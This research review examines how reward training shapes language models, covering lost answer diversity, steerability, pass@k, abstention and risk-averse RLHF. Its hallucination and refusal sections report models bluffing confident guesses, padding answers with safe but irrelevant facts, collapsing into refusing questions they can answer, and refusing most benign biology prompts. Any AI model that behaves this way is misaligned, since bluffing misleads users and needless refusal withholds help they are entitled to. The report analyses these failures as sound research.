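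Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. They report that this recovered no diversity on any task, but their detailed results show that diversity roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks. The summaries also got worse. On news articles, an AI judge preferred the final model's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. On the other tasks, diversity changed much less or fell, so reasoning before answering doesn't explain most of the loss.

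### Removing wrong answers

If a base model gives 16 different answers to a sum and 15 are wrong, a trained model that always gives the right one is much less diverse but has lost only wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all answers and once for the correct ones only. If the correct answers also became more alike, the removal of wrong answers does not explain all of the lost diversity.

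The table applies this to the base model and the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as word limits, and HumanEval, like MBPP, tests programming. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
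| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different shares for real narrowing: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure is probably a mistake, since 38% is the share that came from removing wrong programs. With either set of numbers, most of the loss on IFEval is real narrowing, and most of the loss on HumanEval comes from removing errors.

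The comparison is biased because it can only include problems with at least two correct answers. For the base model these are mainly the easy ones, while the trained model's average also covers harder problems. Even when the narrowing is real, a proportionally large loss can be small in absolute terms if there was little variety to begin with. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi score of only 1.7, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for the trained models.

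Variety among correct answers is useful when a user samples several answers and takes the most common one. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models with similar starting accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the final Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first attempt. Voting added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as diverse, and 7 for the Think model.

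### Better stories that resemble each other

Stories have no single correct version, so a loss of variety is harder to explain as the removal of errors. On a set of story prompts, the base model's 16 stories had a Vendi score of 6.9. The final Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6, and their semantic diversity was 63% lower than the base model's. Yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the diversity and won only about half of their comparisons.

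These figures don't show that better stories require less variety. A base model often fails to follow a request, so it is easy to beat 97% of the time. The judge also compared only one story from each model at a time, so it couldn't tell whether a model's other 15 stories were similar.

The intermediate training stages suggest that some of the loss was avoidable. After supervised fine-tuning, the Instruct model already won 93% of comparisons, with a diversity of 0.276. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 97% and cut diversity to 0.202, a drop of more than a quarter. The four-point gain may understate the improvement, because both the supervised and final models won nearly every comparison. Comparing the two directly would show how much quality improved as diversity fell.

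### Do different models give the same answer?

Asking another model for a second opinion helps only if the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

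Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They used the original answers to estimate the similarity of pairs that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas.

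In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The excess is therefore two- or threefold, substantial but far smaller than it seems from the comparison with unrelated requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used the river, 13.6% used the weaver, and many other images were rarer. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

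Rewording the request increased the measured variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a NoveltyBench result in which a system prompt that asked for novelty helped only marginally. That benchmark uses a classifier to decide whether answers are really distinct.

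Neither study compares the models with their own base versions, so neither shows that reward training caused the similarity. But reward training plausibly contributed. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched people's ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. With a small β, even slight errors of this kind can narrow a model's answers.

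### Can a user still ask for a different view?

A narrow default does little harm if the model can still give other answers on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) called this ability steerability and tested whether one-sided training damages it. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested each copy on questions it had not seen.

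A question counted as steerable only if the model took whichever side it was instructed to take. Before training, 88% of questions were steerable for Llama-3.1. After supervised fine-tuning, only 0.9% were, and the model chose the trained side on nearly every question. It also became much worse at recognising the other side. When asked which answer matched each value, it got both right on 76% of questions before training and 11% afterwards.

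The damage was much smaller when the model answered in its own words than when it answered multiple-choice questions. A judge rated how well the model argued for the untrained side when told to. The average rating fell from about 6.3 to 5.1, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. Some versions that almost never chose the untrained option could still argue for it, so the multiple-choice results overstate what a user would lose in conversation.

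The ability was also easy to restore. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final models on questions only about which answer matched which value. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. A developer may therefore be able to give a model a firm default without making it rigid. However, the recognition questions and the steering instructions had similar wording, which may have made the recovery look better than it was.

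Reward training with a KL penalty had similar effects. In this report's notation, the model chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, on 90% at β = 0.02 and on 92% at β = 0.001. Steerability declined at every setting, and faster when β was smaller. These measurements are less reliable than those for supervised fine-tuning, because the reward-trained models on average put less than half their probability on the two answer letters. All the experiments train a model towards one side of one issue, which is much harsher than ordinary training on many kinds of feedback.

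Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several perspectives in the default itself. The developer specifies a target share q(s) for each perspective s, and a second penalty of strength ω pulls the model's actual shares towards it. If p(s) is the share under ordinary KL-penalised training, the best policy has shares proportional to

p(s)^(1 − a) × q(s)^a, with a = ω / (β + ω).

Suppose ordinary training favours one perspective by 99:1, the target is an even split, and ω = β. Then a is 0.5 and the ratio falls to about 10:1. The relative probabilities of answers within each perspective stay the same, so better-written arguments for each side remain more likely than worse ones. In two preliminary experiments, a practical version of the method brought the model's default on one issue closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of a different issue.

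### Does reinforcement learning shrink what a model can solve?

For tasks with checkable answers, the usual test of lost variety is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained models were better at a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

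A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with seven or more attempts at each problem, the base model solves more problems on average. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

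Pass@256 can fall even when the model can still reach a solution, because the solution may now take more attempts to find. If training had cut the second rate to 0.2% instead of 0%, the trained model would solve that problem within 256 attempts only about 40% of the time.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The trained model still trailed when they raised its sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy, so its lower entropy explained only part of the gap. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left accuracy at one attempt similar but made pass@128 much lower. In theory the penalty preserves the proportions among correct answers, so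 this drop is another sign that training doesn't reach the optimum.

Later work supports the view that short training runs mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and reports that the untrained model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts. Longer training, however, also produced a modest gain in reasoning itself.

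*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can't extend what a model can solve because it never introduces choices outside the base model's distribution, but that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the solution about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 35% of the time. Every step was already in the base model's distribution, but no realistic number of samples would have contained the whole solution.

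Training has nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model past this limit. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, also extends what the model can solve.

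The Olmo 3 results are consistent with this, and they show that semantic diversity can fall while pass@k rises. When the Think model learned from its two teachers, its diversity on geometry problems fell from 0.198 to 0.107, but pass@16 rose from 50% to 60%.

As of 2026, Yue and colleagues' narrower claim holds up well. Standard training on a fixed set of problems tends to improve a model's accuracy on a single attempt more than it expands the range of problems the model can solve in hundreds of attempts. The evidence doesn't support a permanent ceiling at the base model's abilities. It comes mainly from small and medium-sized open models after fairly short training, and Yue and colleagues name longer training and multi-turn interaction as ways past the limit. Changing the objective to reward the best of several attempts can also raise pass@k.

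### Who bears the cost

A user who reads only one answer usually gains. That user gets the right answer to a school maths problem 93% of the time instead of 56%, and never sees the other answers the model might have given. People whose needs differ from the default lose out, especially if the model no longer responds well when they ask for something else.

Whether reward training helps a user who samples many answers depends on the task and the number of samples. With 16 attempts at a geometry problem, the final Olmo 3 models did better than their base model. With hundreds of attempts and a reliable checker, a base model may find more solutions than a trained one. Someone who asks for 16 story ideas to choose from loses the most, since the effective number of distinct stories among the trained models' 16 was only 2.6.

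Lost variety can harm users as a group without any one of them noticing. If 80.5% of answers to a request compare time to a river, two people who make the request independently will both receive that comparison about 65% of the time, and each may be satisfied with it. Ordinary reward training scores every answer separately, so it does not penalize giving a million people the same one. Repeated errors are more harmful than repeated metaphors, because asking again, or asking a similar model, is less likely to reveal them.

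How much variety a population loses also depends on what people would have written without the models. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and human writers might choose it nearly as often as models do. To find out, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people in a small pilot to answer three of the prompts, but they discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

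## Does caution make a single answer vaguer?

A model can be cautious within a single answer by hedging, leaving out details, admitting that it doesn't know, or refusing. Reward training can produce all four, but in most experiments the cause is a reward that penalizes errors, not an aversion to variable scores. When a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer, training encourages confident guesses.

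### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability q of being correct, guessing scores q points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better even when q is tiny, as it is for a stranger's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They argue that optimising for such benchmarks produces models that bluff. Verifiable rewards of 1 and 0 create the same incentive during training.

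An error penalty changes the incentive. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), then answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when q is above t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second figure as 2.) A model that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering at t = 0.5 and loses 0.6 at t = 0.75.

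In a follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that this check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% and correct ones from 71% to 61%. Its score therefore fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when errors carried no penalty, but rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error subtracted 1 point.

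When the prompt announced a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. These models were not cautious enough on obscure facts. The study tested finished models, so it can't show which part of their training was responsible.

### Is abstention a sign of risk aversion?

A risk-neutral model already abstains whenever q is below t, because abstaining then has the higher average reward. Risk aversion raises this threshold. With an error penalty of 1, a model that maximises the average reward answers above 50% confidence, while one that maximises the entropic objective with κ = −1 answers only above 73%. But a risk-neutral model trained with a penalty of about 2.7 would also answer only above 73%, so we can't tell from a model's abstention rate which objective it was trained on. To isolate the effect of risk aversion,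 an experiment would have to keep the rewards fixed and change only κ, or the corresponding setting of another risk measure.

Without an error penalty, neither the entropic objective nor CVaR ever ranks abstaining above guessing, because a guess can't score below the 0 given for abstaining. A variance penalty can do so even then, because it counts the chance of an unusually high score against an answer. At λ = 2, it ranks abstaining above guessing on every question where the model is less than 50% likely to be right.

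### Training a model to follow a confidence target

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to follow whatever threshold t the prompt states. An earlier method with the same rewards had produced models that abstained about equally often at every threshold. The researchers reproduced this failure and traced it to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which removes the effect of the gap's size when a group has only two different scores. Most groups had only one or two different scores, so the size of the penalty rarely affected training.

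They removed the division, but then the largest penalties could dominate the updates. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds. At t = 0.9, the reward for a correct answer fell from 1 to 0.1, and the penalty for an error fell from 9 to 0.9. Both shrink by the same factor, so the confidence above which answering has a positive expected reward stays the same.

As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. If both figures cover the same questions, wrong answers fell from about 26% of the total to 10%, and correct answers fell from about 55% to 41%. Per hundred questions, the model gave 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer correct ones, which is a good result when the penalty for an error is nine times the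 reward for a correct answer.

The objective was the plain average throughout, so none of this caution came from risk aversion. A model can follow a threshold only as well as it can tell which of its answers are likely to be right, and the training barely helped with obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, where the model got only about 5% right when it had to answer, its accuracy fell short of the stated target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for ordinary training.

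### When a model stops answering altogether

Error penalties can also produce far more abstention than the reward justifies. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even with a KL penalty. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log odds of answering, v₀ the log odds before training, and m the average score from answering. In their simplified policy, the gradient with respect to v is

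a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The first factor multiplies both the reward term and the KL term. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the KL penalty does much to make it start again.

Language models share parameters across questions, so penalties on hard questions can discourage answers to easy ones. A model with a separate setting for each question would still learn to answer the easy ones. Suppose half of the questions have a 90% chance of a correct answer and the other half have a 20% chance. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5, answering gains an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses an average of 3.4 on a hard one. If training mainly adjusts a general tendency to answer, it will lower that tendency.

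Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 questions that the model usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, yet the model still got 94% to 97% right when it had to answer. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000.

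The control is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. The objective was again an average, so this extreme caution was a failure of optimisation, not a preference for safe scores. The collapse can look like progress because the average training reward rises from below zero to zero as the model stops answering. The experiment made the model choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse, so it doesn't show how often collapse occurs when models can word their refusals freely. A larger model with seven billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps, but recovered after more than 6,000.

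To avoid the collapse, Che and colleagues made the model answer every question and report its confidence. They rewarded both correctness and accurate confidence, and withheld low-confidence answers only after training. The share of questions answered then rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) also saw collapse when they independently tested published methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They reproduced KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. On those points alone, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 67%. Training runs that used the released learning rate, or skipped a preliminary stage of imitation, collapsed into refusals. The published model abstained on most SimpleQA questions, and its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7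 largely because the metric excludes refusals.

### Precision and detail in long answers

In a long answer, a model can avoid errors by leaving out doubtful claims. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured it with software that splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. If F of T claims pass the check, the paper's basic reward is F/(T + 1).

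A further claim raises this reward on average only if its chance of being correct exceeds F/(T + 1). For example, an answer with nine claims, all correct, earns a reward of 0.9. Adding a tenth claim that is 85% likely to be correct would lower the expected reward to about 0.895, so a risk-neutral model should leave it out, however useful it might be to the reader. Chen and colleagues also tried adding a term that rewards detail, w log(1 + F). At w = 0.1, the tenth claim raises this term by about 0.008 on average, which is more than the loss, so the model should include it.

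All-or-nothing rewards favour short answers much more strongly than graded rewards do. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares a graded reward with one that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be correct, an answer with one claim avoids the penalty 95% of the time and an answer with 20 claims avoids it 36% of the time, although both have an expected precision of 95%.

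Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of their reward. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitation of its own most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
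| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (w = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (w = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (w = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In the imitation stage, the model became more precise by making fewer claims. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and trained the model on the one with the highest precision. This selection may favour short answers even if every claim is equally reliable, because precision varies more when there are fewer claims. If each claim is 60% likely to be correct, ten answers with five claims each include at least one perfect answer about 55% of the time, while ten answers with 30 claims each almost never do. The loss of detail could therefore come from training on the best of ten answers, which rewards variance rather than penalising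 it.

Reinforcement learning with the precision reward did not shorten answers in this way. It increased the number of correct claims but lowered the win rate, because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model that knew almost nothing about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes filled its answer with correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer is vague despite its detail, because it replaces specific claims that might be wrong with safe generalities. Rewarding the model for making more claims made the problem worse, and a reward for relevance largely fixed it.

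Amatya and colleagues got a different result when they reproduced this method with a tenth of the training. On biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, but the number of correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Their training run was too short to refute the original result, but it suggests that the gain in detail may take a long time to appear. They also found that 36% of the model's biographies contained correct but irrelevant claims. Across all the methods that gave long answers, leaving out irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 percentage points.

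Other attempts to reward detail have had mixed success. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models avoided errors by giving answers too brief to be informative. The researchers tried two separate rewards, one for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's and one for the number of claims, but neither fully reconciled accuracy with detail. Very short answers can also have simpler causes. After Amatya and colleagues trained one model on short reference answers to factual questions, it gave one-word replies when asked for long ones.

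### Refusals

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, varies widely between models and subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of all prompts and 91.7% of the benign ones, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all prompts. On open-ended medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. *HealMed* counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no substantive information, so it would miss answers that were merely vague.

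Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. A classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so reward training could have caused at most about a quarter of these refusals.

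The gap between models on biology prompts probably reflects their developers' policies more than any general effect of reward training. A strict policy can produce refusals without risk aversion. If helping an honest user does 1 unit of good and helping a malicious one does 99 units of harm, refusing has the better average outcome whenever the chance of malice exceeds 1%, even though most of the people refused would be honest.

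In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 as an alternative to outright refusal. Earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. The new training penalises unsafe content in the answer and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so a model can give general information and leave out dangerous instructions. In the example above, if the chance of malice is 2%, a full answer is worth −1 on average and a refusal is worth 0. If a partial answer is worth 0.4 and can't cause harm, it is the best of the three. Safe completions therefore recover some usefulness by replacing refusals with deliberately less detailed answers.

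### Graders who dislike hedging

Learned rewards can push in the opposite direction, towards confident wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful statements means that a judge would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. In the human comparisons the researchers examined, raters also marked down expressions of doubt, but they didn't favour expressions of certainty.

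*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that all the reward models it tested preferred answers that stated high confidence. Newer reward models may treat doubt differently. If they don't, an aversion to low scores would discourage hedging, because hedged answers would consistently score low.

The effect of risk aversion on wording depends on how graders score both errors and doubt. Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be correct and the grader notices one error in five. The grader gives the answer −3 if it notices an error and 1 if it doesn't, and it gives "I don't know" 0. The answer's average score is 0.68, so maximising the average favours giving it, although the average would be −0.6 if the grader noticed every error. Under the entropic objective with κ = −1, the same answer has a value of −0.67, so abstaining is better. But if the grader gives −1 to "I don't know", both objectives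 favour the confident answer.

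## What does training on the worst outcomes gain and cost?

In experiments with small models, explicitly risk-averse training raised the lowest scores and sometimes the average. Some methods train on the lowest-scoring answers in a batch, while others penalise a single answer for doing badly on some of its grading criteria. No experiment has yet shown that either approach makes a large current model give terrible answers less often.

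### Keeping only the lowest-scoring answers

Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse RLHF in 2024 to stop models from continuing hostile text with more hostility. (RLHF is reward training based on human preferences.) They began with a version of GPT-2 that had learned to imitate positive film reviews. In each iteration, the model continued 128 review openings, and a classifier scored the continuations for positive sentiment. For the first 30 iterations, the algorithm used all 128 continuations to update the model. It then gradually dropped the highest-scoring ones, and in the last ten of the 194 iterations it used only the worst 40%, or 52 continuations.

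The slow start is there because a model can't learn how to succeed from failures alone. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the success rate is p, the average of the worst fraction α is

max(0, (p − (1 − α)) / α).

At α = 0.4, the objective is zero for every success rate up to 60%. An improvement from 10% to 50% would leave it unchanged, so training would not encourage that improvement. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the problem gets worse as α shrinks towards 0, where CVaR becomes worst-case training.

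The algorithm is milder than its objective suggests. The exact CVaR gradient weights each kept answer by its reward minus the cut-off. This weight is never positive, so the gradient only makes bad answers less likely. Chaudhary and colleagues instead used PPO, which compares each kept answer's score with a learned prediction and then centres the resulting advantages on zero. This reinforces some of the kept answers, much as ordinary training would on a batch with more hard prompts than usual.

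Each batch mixes prompts, so most of the kept answers are to hard prompts. Before training, GPT-2 averaged −0.04 across all the test openings but about −2.6 on the most negative ones.

### Results on hard prompts

The test also defined the tail by prompt. For film reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues took openings that scored −2.5 or lower and averaged the scores of the model's continuations. This average covers only hard prompts, so it can't show whether terrible answers to ordinary prompts became rarer.

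The table gives the results for GPT-2, including two tasks in which the model had to continue text without being toxic. Higher values are better, except for perplexity.

| Training | Film reviews: sentiment | Film reviews: perplexity | Wikipedia comments: non-toxicity | Web text: non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 44.0 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Imitation only | −2.47 | 39.6 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
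| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 44.3 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 47.4 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Chaudhary and colleagues ran both kinds of RLHF with three random seeds. The gains over ordinary RLHF on the toxicity tasks are at least five times their standard errors. The gain on film reviews is larger but less certain, at about twice its standard error, because results varied a lot between runs.

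They used perplexity to check that the text stayed coherent, but they calculated it on a fixed set of human-written positive reviews from the dataset. The increase means that the risk-averse model gives each word in those reviews about 6% less probability. Perplexity on these reviews doesn't directly measure the quality of the model's own writing.

The published samples suggest that the risk-averse model can contradict its prompt, a problem that perplexity would not detect. After an opening that called a film awful and its plot stupid, the model wrote that the acting was fantastic. The ordinary model also drifted into praise, so risk aversion is not the only cause. The same classifier supplied both the training reward and the test score, so a model that learned to contradict its prompt would appear to have improved.

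Variety within each text hardly changed. On film reviews, the share of distinct words fell from 0.887 to 0.874, and the share of distinct word pairs stayed at 0.966. On Wikipedia comments, the share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.922 to 0.956. These measures detect repetition within a text, but not whether the model would give different answers to the same prompt.

### Why did the average rise too?

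A policy that maximises the average reward can't have a lower average than one trained on the worst outcomes, if both reach their optimum under the same limits. Yet risk-averse RLHF raised the average score of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, from 1.01 to 1.24 on film reviews, and that of GPT-2 from 4.29 to 4.58 on web text. Each comparison used one run per method.

Ordinary training evidently left room for higher reward, and hard prompts are a likely source of that improvement. Prompts with a cheerful opening already lead to high scores, so training on them further gains little.

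The risk-averse models may also have moved further from the reference model. The reported averages leave out the KL penalty, and the training code adjusted the penalty's weight, β, automatically, using only the answers it kept. Perplexity rose in both comparisons, from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J and from 147 to 155 on web text. Ordinary training with a smaller β might have reached the same averages, but Chaudhary and colleagues did not test this.

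Lowering α raised both reward and perplexity. On 5,000 film-review prompts, the average reward was 1.57 at α = 0.4, 1.74 at 0.3 and 1.76 at 0.2, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and then 48.6. The last reduction in α therefore barely increased the reward. These runs did not show the expected trade-off, in which the worst outcomes improve but the average reward falls.

### The worst answers to one prompt

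Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring unlucky answers, though their main aim was a policy with an adjustable risk level. They sampled 64 answers to each test prompt and averaged the lowest scores. For comparison, they trained separate policies with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, each at a fixed α. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. The film scores are probabilities of positive sentiment, and the safety scores come from a model that rates harmfulness, where higher means safer.

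| α in training | Films: worst 20% of answers | Films: worst 80% | Safety: worst 20% | Safety: worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

On the film reviews, training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 produced the expected trade-off, gaining 0.37 on the worst fifth of answers and losing 0.10 on the broader average. The gain is a little over twice its standard error, while the loss is well within the noise. On the safety task, the most cautious policy did better on both measures, which again suggests that training at α = 0.9 did not reach its optimum.

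Liu and colleagues also report results for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the figures are oddly regular. On the safety task, all 20 scores for the fixed-α policies are exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M. For Llama, 18 of the 20 are exactly 0.11 higher than for Pythia-70M, and the other two are 0.12 higher. Separate training runs that vary by about 0.2 would almost never produce such constant gaps. These results need to be reproduced before they are used as evidence about larger models, and the results for the smallest model call for some of the same caution.

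The experiments also did not measure helpfulness. The harmfulness model and a separate AI judge both rated only safety on this task, so a policy that refused every request might have scored very well.

### When one criterion hides another

Developers often grade an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, and add up the results. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that different patterns of passes and failures can earn the same total.

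*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how much a serious omission lowers such a sum. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, so an answer could lose its key recommendation and still score higher if it named one more item.

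Montero and colleagues, at Apple, developed RVPO to make such failures cost more. Their method first standardises the score on each criterion within a group of answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does with the reward. If Zⱼ is an answer's standardised score on criterion j and there are M criteria, its advantage is

A = −(1/k) log[(1/M) Σ exp(−k Zⱼ)].

This soft minimum is the entropic objective applied to criteria, with κ = −k. It therefore moves from the plain mean towards the lowest score as k grows.

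A short derivation shows why a small k amounts to a variance penalty. Write each score as Zⱼ = μ + δⱼ, where μ is the answer's mean across criteria, and let σ² be the variance across criteria. Taking μ out of the logarithm gives

A = μ − (1/k) log[(1/M) Σ exp(−k δⱼ)].

When kδⱼ is small, exp(−kδⱼ) is about 1 − kδⱼ + k²δⱼ²/2. The δⱼ average to zero and their squares average to σ², so the expression inside the logarithm is about 1 + k²σ²/2. Since log(1 + x) is about x for small x,

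A ≈ μ − (k/2)σ².

Suppose a thorough medical answer has a standardised score of +2 for detail and −1 for safety, and a balanced answer has 0.4 for both.

| Rule | Thorough answer | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Soft minimum, k = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | −0.36 | 0.4 |
| Soft minimum, k = 2 | −0.65 | 0.4 |
| Mean minus variance (the approximation at k = 2) | −1.75 | 0.4 |
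| Lowest score | −1 | 0.4 |

The plain mean ranks the thorough answer first despite its poor safety score. The soft minimum reverses the order once k exceeds about 0.09. At k = 1, a small improvement in the thorough answer's safety raises its advantage 20 times as much as an equal improvement in its detail.

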